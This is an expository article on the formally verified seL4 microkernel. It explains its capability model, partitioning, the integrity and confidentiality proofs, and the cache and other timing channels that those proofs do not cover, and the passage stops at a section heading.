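# Verified isolation in the seL4 microkernel and the timing channels its proofs exclude

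## Background: the kernel, its partitions and the ways information can leak

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, roughly ten thousand lines of C, that keeps the programs on one computer apart from each other. Researchers at the University of New South Wales and NICTA, an Australian government-funded research institute, developed it between 2004 and 2009. In 2009 they finished a proof that the C code does what its specification requires, the first such proof for a complete operating-system kernel. The proof is machine-checked, meaning that a computer program has gone through every step of the logic. Proofs about security followed. Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*, list research drones, ground vehicles and a communication device with approval for defence use up to "secret" among the systems that run on it.

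### A kernel with almost nothing in it

A processor runs code in one of two modes. Code in kernel mode can access all memory and every device, while code in user mode can access only what the kernel allows. Mainstream systems such as Linux run file storage, networking and device drivers in kernel mode, and Linux has around 20 million lines of kernel-mode code. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, estimates that this code contains tens of thousands of bugs. Any bug that lets an attacker run code in kernel mode gives them control of the whole machine.

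A microkernel keeps something in kernel mode only if moving it out would stop the system from doing its job, according to the seL4 project's FAQ. The rule comes from Jochen Liedtke, who built the first L4 kernel in the early 1990s. In seL4, the file system, the network code and nearly all device drivers are therefore ordinary user-mode programs, each in its own sandbox. An attacker who takes over the network driver gains only the access that driver had.

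seL4 provides almost no services, so developers have to write or port them. Heiser compares programming directly on seL4 to writing in assembly language. One common shortcut is to run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4 and use its drivers.

### Objects and capabilities

Everything the kernel manages is a kernel object, of which there are ten types. A thread object holds the state of one running thread of a program. An address space maps a thread's addresses to physical memory, and a frame is a piece of physical memory that can be mapped into an address space. Endpoints carry messages, while notification objects carry only signals.

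A program accesses an object through a capability, which is an unforgeable reference to the object together with the rights its holder has over it. In every system call, the program points to a capability and names an operation, and the kernel goes ahead only if the capability includes the necessary right. Capabilities sit in kernel memory, in objects called CNodes, and programs refer to them by position. If a program makes up a position that doesn't lead to a capability, the kernel rejects it.

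On Linux, by contrast, a program that Alice starts normally has Alice's access to all of her files. With capabilities, Alice can give an untrusted program only a capability to read the input file and another to write the output file, so the program can't access anything else. This control is fine-grained but laborious to set up. Even one process calling another involves about 50 kernel objects, so developers use tools to generate these arrangements.

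### Why programs supply the kernel's memory

A kernel needs memory for its own records, such as a thread object for each thread and page tables for each address space. Most kernels take this memory from a common pool. seL4 instead gives all the memory left over after booting to the first user program as "Untyped" memory, and from then on it never allocates memory on its own.

A program that wants a new thread must give up some of its own Untyped memory and ask the kernel to "retype" it into a thread object. Only the kernel can then read or write that memory. The program holds a capability to the object. Whoever holds the capability to the original Untyped memory can revoke everything made from it and get the memory back. The kernel makes sure that new objects lie wholly inside the memory they came from and never overlap. Only frames can appear in a program's address space, and frames contain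 no kernel data.

*Kernel Design for Isolation and Assurance of Physical Memory* (Elkaduwe, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2008) gives several reasons for keeping memory allocation policy out of the kernel. Memory is finite, so when programs share a common pool, one program's legitimate requests can starve another. Some kernels evict old records to make room, but then the time a system call takes depends on what other programs have been doing. No single allocation policy suits both a real-time controller and a guest Linux, and changing a policy built into the kernel would mean redoing a significant part of the proofs.

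A more important problem here is that programs can use a common pool to signal to each other. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting about an experimental secure kernel for the PDP-11/45 computer. Its designer explained that a process with access to secrets could send information by using up the disk quota, because a process without that access could notice that the quota was gone. Millen had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a standard formal model of military secrecy. The proof could be correct and still miss the leak, because access-control models of that kind do not represent such channels.

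A shared pool of kernel memory would leak information the same way the disk quota does. In seL4, each program can exhaust only the memory it holds, so dividing memory among user programs also divides the kernel's records about them.

### From one program to two partitions

After seL4 boots, it starts a single user program, the root task, which has capabilities to everything. To give that authority away, the root task splits the free memory into pools, builds a partition from each pool, and sets up whatever communication the partitions should have. It then destroys itself. A partition is a group of programs and kernel objects that the system isolates as one unit (many papers say "security domain"). *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest case, in which there are two pools with one process each and no channel between them, and the system stays in that state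 for as long as it runs.

Only the borders between partitions are static. Inside its own pool, a partition can create and delete threads, pass capabilities around and even host Linux, but it can't get a capability across the border. The kernel does not check whether the borders are where they should be. If the root task leaves a stray capability in the wrong partition before it disappears, seL4 will enforce that arrangement as reliably as it would the intended one.

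The example that runs through everything below comes from Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, the 2013 paper that presented the confidentiality proof. It has two partitions and two connections between them:

| Object | Partition 1 | Partition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page of memory | may read and write | may only read |
| Notification object | may send | may receive |

The partitions share nothing else. The policy allows information to flow from partition 1 to partition 2, but not in the other direction. Suppose that partition 2 holds an encryption key. Partition 2 can read anything that partition 1 writes to the page, but no bit of the key may ever reach partition 1.

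A notification was chosen because its sender never waits. The sender of an ordinary seL4 message waits until the receiver is ready, so the receiver could send information back by being ready or not.

The partitions also share the processor, so Murray and colleagues added a scheduler that gives each partition a fixed slice of time in a fixed order. If partition 2 has nothing to do in its slice, the processor idles. This wastes processor time, but it means the order of partitions never depends on what any of them is doing.

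### Integrity, confidentiality and the comparison of two runs

Integrity means that a running program changes only the state its capabilities authorise it to change. In the example, nothing in partition 1 changes while partition 2 runs, since partition 2 has only the right to read. For this to remain true over time, partition 2 must also be unable to acquire new rights, a property called authority confinement.

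Confidentiality means that a partition learns nothing about another's contents unless the policy permits it. This is harder to define, because no single event counts as a violation. If partition 1 ends up with the number 1 somewhere in its memory, we cannot tell from that run alone whether the 1 came from the key or would have been there anyway.

Noninterference, the standard criterion for whether information leaks, compares two runs of the machine. The runs start in states that are identical except for the key in partition 2, and they last the same number of steps. Any difference in partition 1 at the end means that information about the key reached it, by whatever route. If partition 1 ends up the same for every possible pair of keys, whatever programs the partitions run, then no information about the key got through.

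This covers inference as well as direct reading. If the kernel returned an error code to partition 1 that depended on the key, partition 1 would hold different error codes in the two runs. The comparison is one-sided because the policy allows information to flow from partition 1 to partition 2, so changing the contents of partition 1 may change partition 2. The version that holds for seL4 protects the contents of partitions but does not hide that they ran, which the fixed schedule reveals anyway.

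"Match in every detail" can only mean every detail in the mathematical model of the machine. The same limitation caused problems for the PDP-11/45 kernel.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Concern about information leaks goes back to Lampson (1973). *A Note on the Confinement Problem* describes a customer who has to give confidential data to a service, which is a program belonging to someone else, and wants to be sure that the service won't pass the data to the service's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, which the customer can see, a leak usually leaves no evidence.

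Lampson listed ways a service can leak data to its owner. Some are obvious. The service can keep the data in its own memory until its owner calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. It can also encode data in the bill. File locks are a less obvious route. If the system stops one program from opening a file while another has it open, the service can send one bit without writing anything, by either opening a file or leaving it closed. The owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file and seeing whether the attempt fails.

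The last item on the list matters most here. The service can vary how much it computes and uses the disk, and another program running at the same time can detect the system speeding up and slowing down. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that with suitable encoding the message gets through however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

Only this last kind and its relatives were "covert" in Lampson's terms, meaning that nobody intended them to carry information at all. Usage has since shifted. A covert channel is now any information flow through a mechanism not meant for communication, and it comes in two types:

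- A storage channel works by writing state that another partition can later read. The file lock and the disk quota are storage channels.
- A timing channel works through how long observable events take. The event might be another program's response, or it might be the observer's own progress.

The border between storage and timing channels is blurry. Specialists have described inferring information from the position of a disk arm as both. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) note in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that the distinction is about how someone exploits a channel. It is still useful in practice because ordinary specifications describe state and leave out time.

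Channels also differ in whether the sender cooperates. The worst case is a covert channel in the narrow sense, where a Trojan inside the partition with the secret deliberately signals to a spy outside. In a side channel, the sender is a victim that leaks by accident while doing its normal work. *Background on Time Protection*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, describes a routine that compares two strings and stops at the first character that doesn't match. If one string is a password and the other is an attacker's guess, then the longer the routine runs, the more of the guess is right. Blindly guessing eight lowercase letters takes up to 26⁸ attempts, about 209 billion. Timing the routine lets the attacker work letter by letter, which takes at most 8 × 26, or 208.

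Lampson thought the supervisor (the kernel, in today's terms) could block storage channels with fairly simple techniques if all the storage could be identified. To block the other channels, the supervisor might have to slow programs down or generate spurious disk accesses, and a customer who found that too burdensome could accept a limit on the leak instead. Two years later Steven Lipner came to a similar view. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he held that storage channels can be closed with little overhead, while closing the others seems to slow the system unreasonably. One idea was to let each program see only a virtual clock that depends on its own activity, but the user also has a sense of time outside the system.

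People who worked on Multics, an early time-sharing system, encountered the same problem. According to a recollection on Multicians, a website about the system's history, a timing channel exists if one process's actions affect whether another has to wait for a shared resource. To close the channel through processor demand, the scheduler would have to assign time slots in advance and leave unneeded time idle instead of giving it to other processes. seL4's partition schedule does this, although a system call near the end of a slice can still delay the switch to the next partition.

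The seL4 proofs cover integrity, and confidentiality against storage channels through any state in the kernel's specification. They hold if the hardware behaves as modelled and the root task has set up the partitions correctly. They don't cover timing channels, apart from a coarse count of clock ticks, so they don't rule out partition 1 recovering the key by measuring how long operations take.

### Caches, and how a spy reads them

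The largest source of timing channels is hardware that exists only to speed up programs. Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast caches. If the data is in the cache (a hit), the access is quick. If not (a miss), the processor fetches it from further away and removes other data from the cache to make room.

A cache stores data in fixed-size blocks called lines and groups the lines into sets. Part of the memory address determines which set a piece of data goes to, so two pieces of data compete for space only if their addresses map to the same set. For example, a 32 KiB cache with 64-byte lines and eight lines per set has 512 lines in 64 sets.

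Two other parts of the processor also store information about recent execution. The branch predictor records which way a program's recent branches went, so that the processor can guess the next one and start work early. A wrong guess causes a delay. The translation lookaside buffer (TLB) holds recent translations from the addresses a program uses to physical addresses. The hardware must look up any missing translation in the page tables.

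This is called microarchitectural state. It doesn't change what a program computes, and the instruction set, the official description of the processor that software relies on, leaves it out. A program can't read the contents of the cache directly, but it can infer something about them by timing its own memory accesses.

A Trojan in partition 2 can use the cache to send data to a spy in partition 1. During its time slice, the spy reads enough of its own memory to fill the cache. When partition 2 runs next, the Trojan accesses a lot of memory to send a 1, or hardly any to send a 0. In its next time slice, the spy reads its memory again and times each access. An access is fast if the data is still in the cache and slow if the Trojan has pushed it out. Because a memory address determines which cache set is used, the spy can also tell which sets the Trojan used, so one round can carry far more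 than one bit.

The Trojan accesses only partition 2's memory, and the spy accesses only partition 1's. Both programs have capabilities for everything they do, so the kernel allows it.

The same method works as a side channel when a victim's memory accesses depend on a secret, such as when a cipher uses its key to choose which table entry to read. This is harder because the attacker has to synchronise with a victim that isn't cooperating and filter out the noise. Even a slow channel can expose a key, however. In Millen's example, a 512-bit key leaks at one bit per second, which would take under nine minutes.

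Modern processors guess which instructions a program will need next and execute them early. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) explains that Spectre attacks exploit this to make fragments of innocent code behave like a Trojan. The attacks undermined the long-standing argument that covert channels need a Trojan, which is difficult to plant. Careful vetting of the code in partition 2 can therefore no longer rule out a Trojan there. The seL4 researchers' response, which they call time protection, is to make the operating system partition or reset all shared hardware state. The Trustworthy Systems project page, *Time Protection*, lists publications up to July 2026 and still describes the proof that this works as unfinished.

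## The proof that programs change only what they are authorised to change

The researchers first proved that seL4's C code does only what a much simpler description of the kernel allows, and then proved the security properties, including integrity, about that description. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presents the first proof, of functional correctness, which every later security result depends on.

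### Three versions of one kernel

The proof connects three versions of the kernel. The top one, the abstract specification, describes what each system call does but not how. It covers everything a program can see, including the binary format of the arguments. Where several outcomes are acceptable, it allows all of them. For example, its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread.

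The executable specification describes how the kernel does its work. For example, its scheduler searches queues of threads from the highest priority down. The team wrote the specification in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into the theorem prover's language.

The third version is the C code, which the team wrote by hand from the Haskell, because Haskell programs need a runtime system that is much bigger than seL4 and reclaims memory in a way that doesn't suit real-time systems. A mistake in translating the Haskell into the prover's logic would do no harm, since the proof is about the translated text and ultimately about the C. But the C also has to be translated, and a mistake there could undermine the whole proof, so the team modelled C in great detail, starting with memory as a plain function from addresses to bytes.

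### Refinement as inclusion of behaviours

The versions are linked by refinement. Treat each version as a state machine, and write execution(M, s, t) for the set of observable states that machine M can reach from state s by the sequence of transitions t. In the formulation of Murray and colleagues, a concrete machine C refines an abstract machine A when

execution(C, s, t) ⊆ execution(A, s, t) for all s and t.

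The C code of seL4 refines the abstract specification, which means that the specification allows everything the code can do. The code may do less, since it always picks one particular thread where the specification would accept several. The seL4 team proved this refinement in two steps, first showing that an executable specification refines the abstract one, and then that the C code refines the executable one. These two steps are enough because refinement is transitive.

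The proof works on single steps because nobody can check every possible execution. The team defined a relation R that links concrete states to their corresponding abstract states. They then showed that whenever R holds between a concrete state s and an abstract state σ, and the concrete machine can step from s to s′, the abstract machine can go from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. If this holds for every step, it holds for an execution of any length.

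In the model, a user program may at any moment write any values to any memory it can access. The proof therefore covers buggy and malicious programs, whatever their code.

### Invariants

Matching up steps works only from sensible states. For example, code that follows a pointer behaves correctly only if the pointer leads to a valid object. The proof therefore relies on invariants, which are properties that hold in every state the kernel can reach. Proving an invariant involves showing that every transition preserves it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants. Some are simple, such as the rule that kernel objects never overlap. The hardest are specific to seL4's algorithms.

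Take the reuse of memory. Before the kernel turns a piece of Untyped memory into new objects, it must be certain that nothing still refers to the old ones. Searching the whole system would be slow. Instead, the kernel looks at the capability derivation tree, its record of which capability came from which, and checks whether the Untyped capability has any children. Three facts make this quick check sufficient:

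- If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
- Any capability to an object inside the Untyped memory is a descendant of the Untyped capability.
- If one object refers to another, the kernel can find the first from the second.

If there are no children, there are no capabilities to objects in that memory, so those objects hold no references. By the third fact, nothing else can point to them either. Proving invariants like these took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement, between the two specifications.

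### What the machine checks

People write the proof as a script, which the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL checks. Only a relatively small core of Isabelle has to be correct for the result to be sound, and Isabelle can also export proofs for a separate, simpler checker. The team also derived the rules for reasoning about programs from basic definitions. Assuming them as axioms would have been quicker, but a wrong axiom can make anything provable.

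The finished proof ran to 200,000 lines. Klein writes in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that this was too much for anyone on the team to keep in their head, and that checking it by hand would have given no real confidence. People still have to read the definitions and the final theorem, because Isabelle can't check whether they express what was intended.

If the proof's assumptions hold, including a correct compiler and correct hardware, the kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no malformed system call can subvert it. Proving this required fixing the C code. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification and similar mistakes, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security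 hole. In one place, the code checked for "no interrupt" by comparing with NULL, but the hardware signals it with 0xFF.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues accept that proving the code matches its specification can't show that the specification is what users want. If the specification has bugs, the code will have them too. Proving further properties about the specification itself, as the integrity proof does, reduces that risk.

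### Twenty person-years or twenty-five?

Published figures for the effort differ, mostly because they count different things. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the most detailed breakdown:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Frameworks and proof tools | 9 |
| The two formal specifications | 0.5 |
| First refinement, including invariants | 8 |
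| Second refinement, to C | 3 |
| **Correctness proof in total** | **20.5** |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| **Proof and kernel together** | **22.7** |

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* uses the figure of 25 person-years for design, documentation, implementation and verification together, and Klein says that it includes exploratory work and models the team later dropped. Klein puts the verification of the kernel itself at about 12 person-years, close to the 11.5 in the table once the tools are left out. Murray and colleagues caused some confusion by giving "around 25 person-years" as the cost of the correctness proof alone. A reply on the seL4 mailing list, signed Toby (2015), recommends treating the 2014 paper as authoritative. About 20 person-years is therefore the better figure for the proof, and nearly half of that went into tools that other projects can reuse.

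### A policy as a labelled graph

The proof of functional correctness shows that the kernel follows its specification, but not that the specification keeps partition 2 from writing to partition 1. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved the latter in 2011, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*.

Their first problem was stating it. A running system can easily contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, and the version of seL4 they worked on had 15 types. Listing the allowed effect of every operation at that level would be hopeless. They therefore described the system by three things:

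- The policy is a graph. Its nodes are labels, and its edges are triples such as (S2, Read, S1), meaning that S2 may read S1.
- The abstraction function gives every kernel object and every piece of memory a label. One label may cover thousands of objects.
- The subject is the label of whoever is running now. The kernel's own actions during a system call count as actions of the subject that made the call.

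There are a few types of edge. Read and Write are for memory, and Send and Receive are for messages. Reset lets a subject return an endpoint to its initial state. Grant lets a sender attach capabilities to its messages. Any other authority counts as complete control over the target, which Sewell and colleagues named "Everything" and later papers call Control. The list has grown with the kernel, and *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022) lists eleven types.

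In the two-partition example, everything in partition 1, including the shared page, has the label S1, and everything in partition 2, including the notification object, has the label S2. Apart from each partition's authority over itself, Murray and colleagues draw two edges, one allowing S1 to send to S2 and the other allowing S2 to read S1.

### When a policy matches the machine

A graph on paper proves nothing about a running kernel. The link is a condition that the formal text calls pas-refined, written here as refined(p, s). It requires that all the authority present in state s, once the abstraction function has replaced objects by labels, is included in the policy p:

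authority(s), relabelled ⊆ policy.

The policy must allow everything that programs in the system can currently do, and it may allow more.

The authority in a state comes from more than the capabilities each program holds. Page tables also give access to memory. A thread waiting to finish sending a message has authority too, because the kernel saves time by not checking its capability again when the message goes through. If the definition of authority had missed either of these, the theorem would be about a system with less authority than the real one.

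The policy must also be well-formed. There are four rules:

1. The subject has Control over no label except its own.
2. The subject has every kind of authority over its own label.
3. If one label may Grant through an endpoint and another may Receive from it, each has Control over the other.
4. If an interrupt may send a message to some label, the subject may send to it too.

The first rule is needed because two partitions are not really separate if one has complete control over the other. The last is needed because the proof attributes everything that happens to the current subject, and an interrupt can arrive while any program is running and wake a thread elsewhere.

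Rule 3 has the largest practical effect. Suppose partition 2 is running and a Grant connection exists between it and partition 1. Rule 3 then requires partition 2 to have Control over partition 1, which rule 1 forbids. So there can't be a Grant connection between partitions in either direction.

Without such a rule, partition 1 could attach capabilities to its messages and so send partition 2 a copy of its read-and-write capability for the shared page. Partition 2 could then write to the page, although the policy allows it only to read.

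Sewell and colleagues give two further reasons for the rule. First, a sender that puts a capability into a receiver's collection can later remove it, which changes the receiver's state. Second, a message of this kind goes through only when both sides are ready, so if the sender is already waiting, the capability arrives during the receiver's system call. In the formal model, the receiver then seems to have created new authority from nothing. The researchers thought that more complicated definitions could relax the rule in both directions, and they saw no strong reason to forbid Grant from a trusted component to an untrusted one. However, they found the exception difficult to state properly and had not needed it in practice.

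### Two theorems about one step

Both theorems are about a single step of the kernel, from a state s to a state s′:

- **Authority confinement:** if refined(p, s), then refined(p, s′).
- **Integrity:** if refined(p, s), then integrity(p, s, s′).

Both theorems also assume that the kernel's invariants hold and that the running thread belongs to the subject named in p. The functional-correctness proof had already established the invariants, so someone applying the theorems mainly has to check the policy and the starting state.

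The predicate integrity(p, s, s′) compares the two states object by object and requires a justification for every difference. An object with the subject's own label may change in any way. The contents of a memory frame may change if the subject has Write authority over the frame's label. If a thread is waiting for a message on an endpoint and the subject has Send authority over that endpoint, the thread's registers may change, but only if the message arrives and the thread wakes up. A few similar rules deal with receiving messages and resetting endpoints. If no rule applies, the object must be the same in both states.

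Integrity alone would guarantee little after the first step, because partition 2 might acquire the right to write to the shared page and then use it. Authority confinement rules this out. Suppose the root task leaves the machine in a state s₀ for which refined(p, s₀) holds. Integrity limits what can change in the step to s₁, and confinement gives refined(p, s₁), which is the precondition for applying both theorems to the step to s₂. The argument repeats for as long as the system runs.

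To join the steps together, Sewell and colleagues proved that integrity is transitive:

integrity(p, s₀, s₁) and integrity(p, s₁, s₂) imply integrity(p, s₀, s₂).

The subject changes when partitions take turns running, so the proof also includes a version of the theorem for sets of subjects. If no partition in the system needs special trust, one policy that is well-formed for all partitions covers the whole execution.

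### A system with one trusted component

Well-formedness depends on which component is running, and this is useful when one component needs more authority than the rules allow. Sewell and colleagues give the example of a device that connects a terminal to one of two secret networks at a time and must never let information pass between them. An untrusted router, which is a complete Linux system, carries the traffic. When the user switches networks, a small router manager destroys the router and starts a fresh one connected to the other network.

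The manager has Control over the router, so the policy is not well-formed while the manager runs. It is well-formed while the router or any other untrusted part runs, so the theorems bound everything that happens until the manager runs. For that step, somebody has to verify the manager's code and work out the state it leaves behind. A new policy then describes the new connections, and the theorems apply again. Nobody has to verify Linux, but the guarantee depends on the separate argument about the manager.

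### What partition 2 can change

When partition 2 runs in the earlier two-partition example, it can change anything labelled S2, including its own encryption key. Its only authority over S1 is Read, and no integrity rule permits a change on the basis of Read authority, so nothing in S1 changes.

An ordinary write to the shared page fails because partition 2's page table maps the page as read-only. System calls are the harder case, because the kernel can write anywhere on a caller's behalf, regardless of the caller's page table. Partition 2 might request that the kernel remap the page with write access. If that worked, the new state would contain Write authority from S2 to S1, which authority confinement rules out. Partition 2 might also pass unusual arguments to try to make the kernel store a result in partition 1's memory. That write would count as partition 2's own, so integrity rules it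 out. The theorem covers every call with every argument, so it does not depend on anyone having anticipated these attacks.

The claim that nothing in partition 1 changes also depends on the use of a notification object. With an ordinary endpoint, partition 2 could wake a sender waiting in partition 1 by receiving its message. Integrity permits that change, so the theorem would still be true, but the claim would be false.

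Partition 1 can change the shared page and signal the notification object, which may wake a waiting thread in partition 2. Partition 1 has no Write authority over S2, so it can't overwrite the key in partition 2's private memory.

The theorem's usefulness depends on how the designers assign labels. Suppose they let partition 2 write to the shared page but left the page labelled S1. The policy would then need a Write edge from S2 to S1, and the theorem would no longer rule out partition 2 writing to any of partition 1's other memory frames. The actual capabilities might still prevent those writes, but the theorem wouldn't prove it. Brecknell recommends giving shared resources their own labels, which avoids the problem.

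### What integrity leaves open

Integrity does not guarantee secrecy. A subject may change its own state in any way, including by filling it with another subject's secrets. If partition 1 made a system call and the kernel copied partition 2's key into partition 1's registers, only partition 1 would have changed, during its own turn, so the integrity theorem would still hold. Ruling this out requires a separate proof that compares two runs.

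The proof also does not show that the programs work correctly. Partition 1 is authorised to write to the shared page, so it can write nonsense there. If partition 2 uses what it reads there without checking it, it may corrupt its own data, which it is also authorised to change.

The theorem also doesn't show that the policy is sensible, just as the kernel doesn't check where the root task put the partition boundaries. A policy that lets partition 1 write to partition 2's private memory can still be well-formed, and the theorem then holds even if partition 1 overwrites that memory.

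### Why the second proof was so much cheaper

Sewell and colleagues finished the proof in four months and estimated the effort at about ten person-months. Klein and colleagues later counted each contributor's work week by week and got 7.4 person-months. The proof is 10,500 lines long. It revealed no behaviour that broke integrity and required no changes to the kernel, although a few odd rights, such as read-only capabilities to threads, had already been removed during an earlier proof.

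Most of the saving in effort came from proving the theorems about the abstract specification instead of the C code. Both theorems have the form "if this holds before a kernel call, that holds after it", and refinement guarantees that such statements also hold for the C code without further work. Confidentiality needs extra conditions before refinement preserves it. When both are written in the same notation, the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the source code would have taken about ten times the effort.

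The capability derivation tree shows why integrity would have been harder to prove directly for the C code. In C, the tree is a linked list, and neighbours in the list can belong to different partitions. When partition 2 deletes one of its own capabilities, the kernel may have to update a pointer stored beside a capability of partition 1, which changes bytes in partition 1. The abstract specification records only which capability is the parent of which, so in the specification the same deletion changes only partition 2. Sewell and colleagues thought a version of integrity that allowed for the pointers would be extremely difficult to work with.

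The theorem's guarantee about user memory carries over exactly to the running C code. For the kernel's private data, the guarantee covers only differences between states that appear in the abstract specification. Sewell and colleagues argue that this is enough for integrity, because programmers reason about the kernel's specified behaviour and don't need its internal pointers.

The simple policy also made the proof easier. The team had twice tried to prove that seL4 refines the take-grant model, a classic theory of how capabilities spread. Both attempts stalled because one seL4 system call corresponds to several take-grant steps, and capabilities can move or disappear in between. With a fixed graph as the upper bound, the team only had to show that each call stays within it.

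## The proof that secrets do not flow through stored state

The integrity theorem would still hold if the kernel copied partition 2's key into partition 1's registers whenever partition 1 made a system call. In 2013, Murray and colleagues finished a proof that rules out this and other leaks through stored state for seL4's 8,830 lines of C. They assumed that once the root task has finished, every program in every partition is malicious and all of them work together. They also assumed that the attacker knows the configuration and all of the code, including the kernel's, and lacks only the contents of the other partitions.

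Murray, Matichuk and colleagues had worked out the definitions a year earlier in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*. The theorem guarantees only what those definitions express.

### From authority to information flow

The integrity proof uses a policy about authority, which sets out who may read from, write to or send to whom. Confidentiality needs a policy about which partitions may pass information to which others. Murray and colleagues gave rules for computing this second policy from the first, so designers don't write it by hand.

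The computation starts with each partition's extent, which is the set of labels from which information can flow directly to the partition. The extent always includes the partition's own label and every label the partition has authority to read. It also includes any label whose state the kernel reads during one of the partition's system calls and then reveals through the call's results or effects.

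Information may flow from partition A to partition B, written A → B, if A can affect any label in B's extent. A can affect a label if the integrity theorem's rules permit some step in which A changes an object with that label.

The two-partition example works out like this:

- Partition 1's extent is {S1}, because it has no authority to read anything in partition 2.
- Partition 2's extent is {S1, S2}, because it may read the shared page, which has the label S1.
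- P1 → P2 holds. Partition 1 can change its own objects, and those are in partition 2's extent. Its right to signal partition 2 would also have been enough.
- P2 → P1 does not hold. The only label in partition 1's extent is S1, and partition 2's Read authority over S1 never permits a change to it.

This policy is coarse. Partition 2 can read only one of partition 1's pages, but partition 2's extent contains everything labelled S1, so the confidentiality theorem protects none of partition 1's memory from partition 2.

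Information can flow in both directions through an ordinary endpoint, where the sender waits for the receiver. The proof doesn't rule out that flow, but the team still had to show that the endpoint leaks nothing to anyone else.

The arrows A → B and B → C do not imply A → C, so designers can make secrets pass through a trusted step before they leave. For instance, they might connect a partition that holds secrets to one that encrypts, and connect only the encrypting partition to the network.

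### The scheduler as a partition that only sends

When a system call arrives, the kernel must check the scheduler's records to find out which thread made it. Older definitions of noninterference permanently assigned each action to one security level, so they couldn't express leaks through the scheduler. If a kernel decided whether to run a low-security thread by checking whether a high-security thread was ready, the low-security thread could learn about the other thread from its own turns to run.

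Murray and colleagues dealt with this by treating the scheduler as a partition too, here called Sched. It includes the identity of the running partition and, in seL4, the number of ticks left in the current time slice. The policy has to allow Sched → P for every partition P, because a partition can tell when it is running. If other partitions could also send information to Sched, information could flow from any partition through Sched to any other, and the policy would no longer forbid anything. The policy therefore allows no flow into Sched except from Sched itself.

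The team had to prove that nothing a partition does or contains can influence which partition runs next. seL4's original priority scheduler didn't isolate partitions, so they added a fixed partition schedule. Priorities still decide which thread runs inside a partition, but that choice depends only on the partition's own state.

### One step per timer tick

The abstract specification is a state machine, and the version used for this proof is 4,970 lines of Isabelle. Each state records the machine's mode. A thread runs in user mode until a system call, fault or interrupt transfers control to the kernel. The kernel handles the event, the scheduler picks a thread, and the machine returns to user mode, or enters idle mode if no thread is ready.

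In the original correctness proof, a single transition covered everything from kernel entry to kernel exit. Murray and colleagues split it into smaller steps, because a system call belongs to the partition that made it while scheduling belongs to Sched. They then had to prove correctness again for the new machine.

The model represents interrupts, which come from outside the kernel, with an interrupt oracle. The oracle is an infinite list of values from 0x00 to 0xFF, with a counter for the current position. The value 0xFF means that no interrupt is waiting. Each time the kernel checks for an interrupt, the counter moves forward by one and the kernel gets the value at the new position. The proof covers every possible list, but the theorem requires all interrupts except the timer's to be off, so a check finds either a timer tick or nothing.

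The counter caused a problem because it acts as a crude clock. During long system calls, such as revoking everything made from a piece of Untyped memory, the kernel checks for interrupts at certain points. Suppose a program in partition 2 revokes ten capabilities if some bit of the key is 0 and a thousand if it is 1. The number of checks differs, so the counter ends up in a different position. Every partition is allowed to know that position, so in this model the bit has leaked.

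On a real machine, partition 1 can't read the interrupt state until it next runs, after a timer tick, so the team merged the small steps into large ones. One large step covers everything the running partition does from the kernel's exit until the next tick. Another covers Sched's work, from the tick until the kernel exits again. However many checks partition 2 causes, its large step always ends with the counter at the next tick on the list.

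The model leaves out fine-grained time. Its only clock is the counter, which has the same value at the end of a partition's step whatever the partition did. Reading memory within the step produces a value but takes no particular amount of time, so the model does not distinguish a cache hit from a cache miss. A spy that times its own reads is therefore using information that the model doesn't contain. The model also omits the delay that occurs on real hardware when a system call begins just before a tick and makes the next partition start late.

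### Nonleakage

Two states s and t look the same to a partition P, written same(P, s, t), if every object in P's extent is identical in both. For the scheduler, same(Sched, s, t) means that the running partition, the number of ticks it has left, and the clock are the same in both states.

Let s be a state where the key in partition 2 is 0000, and let t be an identical state except that the key is 1111. Then same(P1, s, t) and same(Sched, s, t) are true, but same(P2, s, t) is false.

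Since information can legitimately pass along a chain of partitions, the definition also has to track who could have influenced whom during a run. The function sources(n, s, P) gives the set of partitions that may inform P, directly or through others, over the n steps starting from state s. If s′ is the state after the first of those steps, then:

- sources(0, s, P) = {P}.
- sources(n + 1, s, P) contains everything in sources(n, s′, P). It also contains the partition running in s, if that partition may inform some member of sources(n, s′, P).

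(If a step has several possible outcomes, the 2013 definition counts only partitions that qualify for all of them.)

Under the policy A → B → C, with no arrow from A to C, whether A is a source for C depends on the order in which A and B run (ignoring Sched's steps). If A runs and then B, A is a source, because information can flow from A to B and then from B to C. If B runs and then A, A is not a source, because any information from A reaches B too late for B to pass it on.

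Nonleakage is the property that Murray and colleagues proved for seL4:

> For all reachable states s and t, every partition P and every n: if same(Sched, s, t) holds, and same(Q, s, t) holds for every Q in sources(n, s, P), then the states reached after n steps from s and from t look the same to P.

In the two-key example, the sources for partition 1 can only include partition 1 and Sched, however long the run, because partition 2 has no arrow to either. The 0000 and 1111 states are the same for partition 1 and for Sched. So partition 1 ends with the same contents in both runs, and no program in it can have found out which key partition 2 holds.

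The policy allows information to flow from partition 1 to partition 2. When partition 2 is the observer, partition 1 therefore becomes a source as soon as it takes a step. The two starting states must then also agree on partition 1's contents, so nonleakage does not protect those contents from partition 2.

### Contents are secret, running is not

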